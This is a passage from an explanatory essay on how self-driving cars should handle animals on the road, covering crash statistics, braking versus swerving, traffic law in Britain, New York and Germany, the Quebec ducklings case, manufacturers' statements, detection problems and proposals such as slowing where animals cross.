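Collisions with animals also hurt people. From 2020 to 2024, police in the United States recorded an average of 353,800 such crashes a year, with 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths. Potter reports these figures, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year*. In Europe, collisions with deer and other hoofed animals kill about 300 people a year and injure 30,000, according to Grilo and colleagues.

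Drivers hit many more animals than the police record. The insurer State Farm (2025) estimated that Americans made 1.7 million claims for animal collisions in the year to June 2025, almost five times the number of police-reported animal crashes. More than 1.1 million of the claims involved deer.

Estimates of human deaths depend on which crashes researchers include. The annual totals in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) average about 200 deaths for the same five years, 77 fewer than the AAA figure. IIHS counts a death only if the crash began with a vehicle hitting an animal. The plan for the AAA study, AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026), also covered drivers who crashed while trying to avoid an animal. Deaths in those crashes may account for much of the gap.

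People on motorcycles face by far the greatest danger. The table uses figures for 2024 from Wisconsin DOT's *2024 deer crashes fact sheet*.

| Vehicle that hit a deer | Crashes | Deaths | Serious injuries | Deaths and serious injuries per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 221 | 7 | 87 | 425 |
| Passenger vehicle | 17,376 | 2 | 12 | 0.8 |

A deer in front of a car is a fairly small danger to the people inside, and a moose is a much larger one. Avoiding either collision protects both the people and the animal, so their interests usually coincide. A hedgehog poses almost no danger to a car, so braking for it can only add to the risk for people, even if the added risk is tiny. In that case, the interests of people and animals can conflict.

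### Braking or swerving for a deer

Road safety bodies generally advise drivers to brake and stay in their lane. In New Jersey crash data that Potter reports, 4.5% of drivers who hit a deer were injured, compared with 27% of those who swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object.

This comparison makes swerving look worse than it is, because it leaves out drivers who swerved and hit nothing. If fewer than one in six swerves ended in such a collision, swerving would injure fewer drivers than hitting the deer. Researchers can't work out the actual share from police records, because few drivers report a swerve in which they hit nothing. The comparison also leaves out injuries to people in the other vehicle, which would count against swerving.

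For a car facing a deer, the advice to brake in a straight line still looks sound, and it agrees with Davnall's argument about tyre grip. The deaths that IIHS counts might also seem to support swerving, since hitting the animal was the most harmful event in 63% of them, compared with 12% for rollovers and 8% for fixed objects. But these figures exclude drivers who swerved, missed the animal and died hitting a tree. They also include motorcyclists, who made up nearly half of the deaths in the AAA study and for whom hitting an animal is very dangerous.

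The advice does not automatically apply to moose, elk or bison. A moose's legs are so long that a car's bonnet can pass under its body, which then hits the windscreen and roof. A self-driving car may therefore need to tell a moose from a deer to protect its passengers, whatever its designers think about the value of animals.

### The law for human drivers

In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after a collision that injures any horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. They must give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or report the collision to the police within 24 hours. The list omits cats, deer and foxes. It follows ownership and farming more closely than capacity to suffer, since a cat can presumably feel as much pain as a goat.

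New York State's list is shorter but includes cats. A driver there who injures a horse, dog, cat or cattle must stop, try to find the owner or an officer, and take reasonable steps to get care for the animal. Both laws apply after a collision, so neither determines whether a driver should have braked.

A driverless car can comply with such a law only if it detects that it has hit something. The simplest design would have the car stop safely after any unexplained contact and send its camera images to a remote employee. The software would not need to distinguish listed species from others, and an injured animal that is not on the list, such as a fox, might also get help.

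Under section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, a driver with another vehicle behind may not brake hard without a compelling reason. A person in the road is clearly such a reason, and a large animal usually is too, because hitting it could injure the people in the car. Courts have disagreed about small animals. Some have made the driver who braked pay for part of the damage, while others have held the driver behind fully responsible for following too closely.

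Germany's Federal Court of Justice has considered swerving for animals mainly in disputes about who pays for a damaged car. German insurance often covers collisions with game, and may also cover damage from a reasonable attempt to avoid one. In 1996 the court refused this cover to a driver who had swerved for a hare, because such a small animal posed too little danger to the car to justify the risk of swerving. In 2007 it held that swerving for a fox is not always grossly negligent. The court compared the risks that swerving and collision posed to people and property, and the value of the animal's life had little effect on the result.

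#### The ducklings in Quebec

The best-known criminal case about stopping for animals comes from Canada. In June 2010, Emma Czornobaj stopped her car in the left lane of a highway south of Montreal to help some ducklings. A motorcycle hit the car, killing André Roy and his 16-year-old daughter, Jessie. In 2014 a jury convicted Czornobaj of criminal negligence causing death and dangerous driving causing death. The judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail, which she could serve at weekends, and banned her from driving for ten years. Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 2017.

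The case is weak evidence that braking for an animal is a crime. A criminal conviction in Canada requires a marked departure from how a reasonable person would drive, and leaving a car standing in a fast lane is much more dangerous than slowing briefly. Every approaching rider must notice in time that the car is not moving, and at 100 km/h, a rider who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 m to stop.

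The stopping-within-sight rule requires a rider to be able to stop for a stationary car. That did not excuse Czornobaj, because one road user's duty to look ahead doesn't entitle another to create a hazard. A company whose cars waited for ducks on a motorway could not use the duty of the drivers behind as an excuse either. The same wait on a quiet street with a 30 km/h limit would endanger almost nobody. The right response to the ducklings depends more on the road and the traffic than on how much a duckling matters.

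### Germany's 2021 act and international rules

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must take into account the importance of each, with human life as the highest priority. If the choice is between human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

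This is close to rule 7 of the German ethics code, but the act does not mention animals and gives first place only to human life. Rule 7 puts preventing any personal injury ahead of protecting animals. Suppose a car must either kill a dog or create a slight risk of spraining a passenger's wrist. Rule 7 favours the passenger. Under the act, the designers must consider how important each interest is, and a court might conceivably accept that the dog's life matters more.

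Other German laws suggest that an animal is more than property. The constitution has required the state to protect animals since 2002. Under the civil code, animals are not things, although the rules on things mostly still apply to them. The Animal Welfare Act makes it a crime to kill a vertebrate without reasonable cause. Avoiding danger to a motorcyclist would surely be a reasonable cause for hitting a hedgehog. Saving two seconds on an empty road is a much weaker one. However, lawmakers wrote the offence for people who kill deliberately, and it is unclear whether it could apply to a decision made in software.

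Self-driving cars in Germany must follow the traffic rules, so they too have a duty not to brake hard without a compelling reason. They can comply more easily than people can, because a car with rear-facing sensors can check whether anyone is close behind and brake hard for a hedgehog only when the road behind is clear.

International rules are even less specific. Neither EU Regulation 2022/1426 nor UN Regulation 157 ranks people and animals. Regulation 157 defines an imminent collision risk in terms of "another road user or an obstacle", so a deer presumably counts as an obstacle. UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, requires tests with cars, pedestrians and bicycles but not animals, so a manufacturer can get approval for a braking system that has never been tested with a model deer.

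The situation is similar for robots on the pavement. Tran, Parker and colleagues point out in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) that a safety standard for personal care robots groups animals and bystanders together as "safety-related objects". This category at least gives designers a reason to make a robot avoid animals, but it does not distinguish a dog, which may run away or bite, from a piece of furniture.

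### What manufacturers have said

The clearest public statement from a company running driverless cars is from David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo. In the Wall Street Journal article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, Berk (2024) asked whether a car may weigh the lives of large and small animals differently. Margines said Waymo's cars avoid large animals because the priority is "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, he said, the software takes into account that braking or swerving "can be dangerous in and of itself".

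Both answers are about danger to people. By that reasoning, a deer gets more protection than a chipmunk because only hitting the deer could hurt a passenger. The statement fits both strict priority for people and a policy that ignores very small risks to them. Margines did not say how much danger is enough to justify hitting a chipmunk. Braking is dangerous when a motorcyclist is close behind but nearly harmless on an empty street, so danger to people can't justify ignoring small animals everywhere.

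The right response is less clear for midsize animals such as porcupines, foxes and pets. They are too small to be much of a threat to passengers but large enough for sensors to detect, and people care about many of them. Berk raised this question but did not report an answer from Waymo.

Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worried that programmers would favour humans and pets, but he preferred even that compromise to ignoring animals altogether. He also thought that experts and regulators, rather than the market, should guide these decisions.

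Other companies have mostly talked about detection. Tran and colleagues report that Volvo developed a system that uses radar and machine learning to respond to large animals based on their size, distance and movement, and that Mercedes has used infrared cameras to make large animals easier to see at night. Price reported that Tesla's promised update was also for detecting animals at night. Better detection helps only if the car responds, so a buyer or regulator would also need to know when the car brakes.

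Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about self-driving cars. The point applies to animals, though he was not talking about them in particular. An expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues said that sparing animals can cost a delivery company money by slowing its deliveries. The same expert imagined a button that would turn animal avoidance on or off, a setting that a regulator could inspect.

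### Detecting an animal and predicting its path

Tran and colleagues looked for real encounters with animals in 39 YouTube videos, 15 of which showed cars on the road, mainly Teslas and Waymos. The cars detected the animal more often than not. Two videos showed Teslas hitting stationary deer at night. In others, a Tesla's screen showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian.

We can't tell how often cars fail from videos that people choose to upload, and a car's screen may not match what its driving software uses. One Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its screen. Still, the mistakes matter if a car ranks people above animals, because it must first tell them apart.

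These cases involve both a driver-assistance system and driverless taxis, which have similar difficulties detecting animals. A small animal covers few pixels in a camera image and reflects few lidar pulses. Infrared cameras, which detect body heat, work well for a deer on a cold night, but less well when the road is nearly as warm as the animal. They help little with a frog or a snake, whose body is close to the temperature of its surroundings.

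Software also needs examples to learn from, and images of most wild animals are scarcer than images of dogs. The records that Grilo and colleagues compiled include 2,283 species and subspecies, and an animal may be in any posture, partly hidden by grass or by its herd. Engineers can add artificial images to the training data, or train the car to avoid any solid object, even one it cannot identify.

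A car that tries to avoid every object will often brake needlessly, because roads are full of harmless things the size of a hedgehog. As an invented example, suppose a car meets 200 leaves, bags and scraps of tyre for every hedgehog, and its software flags 90% of the hedgehogs and 2% of the rubbish. It would brake for about four pieces of rubbish for each hedgehog it meets, so fewer than one in five brakings would protect an animal. Any detector of rare small animals has this difficulty, but the car can limit the harm by slowing gently while its sensors collect more data.

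Even perfect detection doesn't show where an animal will go. An expert in Tran and colleagues' study said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, tend to follow set paths. A dog on a lead behaves differently from a loose one. Tran and colleagues report that Waymo's system had detected the small dog that one of its cars killed in San Francisco in 2023. If so, the failure lay in predicting the dog's path or in choosing how to respond, and a better camera might not have prevented the death.

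Researchers have paid little attention to what self-driving cars do about animals. Only nine of the 45 papers Tran and colleagues reviewed were empirical studies of how animals and autonomous machines interact, and those nine also covered drones, delivery robots and lawnmowers. In one study, many robotic lawnmowers failed to detect hedgehogs, especially small ones, and injured them. Lawnmowers move at walking pace, so detecting animals well is hard even when a machine has plenty of time.

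### Bendel's proposals for sorting animals

Oliver Bendel, a Swiss-based specialist in machine ethics, was among the first to ask how cars could protect animals. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals* (2014), he proposed emergency braking systems that distinguish between species, and even between individual animals. The car's response might depend on whether an animal can suffer, whether it is healthy and whether its species is endangered. Bendel stressed that these facts would not automatically determine what the car does, and that it should not create unnecessary risks for people.

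Sorting animals by type is worthwhile where it helps the car drive. Identifying a moose helps the car estimate how dangerous a collision would be, and identifying a kangaroo helps it allow for sudden movement. Neither use requires a judgment about how much the animal's life is worth. Broad groups would probably be enough, since a car brakes in much the same way for a red deer and a fallow deer.

Judging an animal's health or rarity in the last half second is much less promising. To show that software could tell species apart, Bendel cited a program that had identified four kinds of fish with 99.4% accuracy. Telling thousands of species apart in the dark, at speed and from any angle, is far harder. Mistakes also matter more when the car uses the result to decide whether to brake.

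Designers could instead use maps to protect rare species. Heavy losses on the roads could wipe out a species that breeds slowly, even if a common species might survive them. The giant anteater has more entries in Grilo and colleagues' records than any other threatened species. A car could use a map to drive more slowly at night on roads through the anteater's habitat, without having to recognise the animal. This would also help other animals on those roads.

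Bendel also proposed electronic tags for farm animals and pets that would alert nearby cars. A tag could reveal a cow that cameras can't see behind a hedge. But the chips that vets implant in cats and dogs can be read only from a few centimetres away, so owners would have to put collars with transmitters on their pets. Wild animals would remain untagged, so cars that relied on tags would mostly protect animals that people own.

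The proposal for road signs is more practical. Existing systems can read a sign that warns of deer, and Bendel suggested linking them to the brakes. A sign could also transmit what the danger is and whether it is currently present, for example because a sensor has detected deer beside the road. In his proposal, cars would share these warnings with one another, so a car could slow down before any deer was in view.

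Bendel recognised that snails and insects are too small for a car to detect, and that a very elaborate system of rules could itself be dangerous. That danger is a good argument for using the simplest measure that works.

### Slowing down where animals cross

Driving more slowly in the right places protects animals without any ranking of whom to protect first. The table assumes a dry road, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s². In one case the car detects a deer standing in its lane 40 m ahead, and in the other a deer leaps out 20 m ahead and stays in its path.

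| Speed | Deer standing 40 m ahead | Deer leaping out 20 m ahead | Extra time over 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | Hit at 34 km/h | Hit at 69 km/h | none |
| 70 km/h | Car stops | Hit at 55 km/h | 1 min 4 s |
| 60 km/h | Car stops | Hit at 39 km/h | 2 min 30 s |

Slowing to 70 km/h for 10 km saves the standing deer and adds about a minute to a passenger's trip. The car still hits the leaping deer, but with less force on the people inside. Designers would have to choose carefully where and when cars slow down to keep the total delay small.

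Darkness is a better guide than the season to when a car should slow down for animals. Most American animal crashes happen on rural roads with limits of 45 mph (72 km/h) or more, often after dark, according to Potter. Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* reports that collisions in Australia are most likely in the evening, overnight and in the early morning, based on claims to the insurer AAMI. Just over 40% of the American crashes happen between September and December, which is a third of the year, so slowing down only in those months could not prevent most of them.

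The season in which cars should slow down also depends on whom the designers want to protect. Crashes with animals in the United States peak in autumn, when deer breed, but human deaths in these crashes were highest from July to September in 2024. The most likely explanation is that more people ride motorcycles in summer. A policy based only on human deaths would therefore slow cars too early in the year to protect the most deer.

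Maps of past collisions could help narrow down the places. About 92% of the locations that Grilo and colleagues collected are accurate to within 30 m. But 60% of the records come from Europe and only 0.3% from Africa, so a car that relied on them would wrongly treat many African roads as free of animals. A company could fill the gaps with records from its own fleet, including animals its cars detected but did not hit.

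### Checking under the car

An animal under a parked car is the easiest case to settle, because waiting at the kerb endangers almost nobody. To prevent another death like the cat KitKat's, a company could fit a small camera or heat sensor under the car and program the car not to move off while something warm is there.

Nissan has encouraged drivers in Japan to knock on the bonnet in winter in case a cat has crept inside for warmth. A driverless car could also play a short tone and wait a few seconds before moving, which would make up for the quietness of electric motors. Some of the experts Tran and colleagues interviewed warned that animals may find high-frequency signals uncomfortable, so the designers would have to test the tone on cats. A frightened cat might stay where it is, so if the sensor still detected something after the tone, the car could ask its passenger or a remote employee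 to look before it moved.
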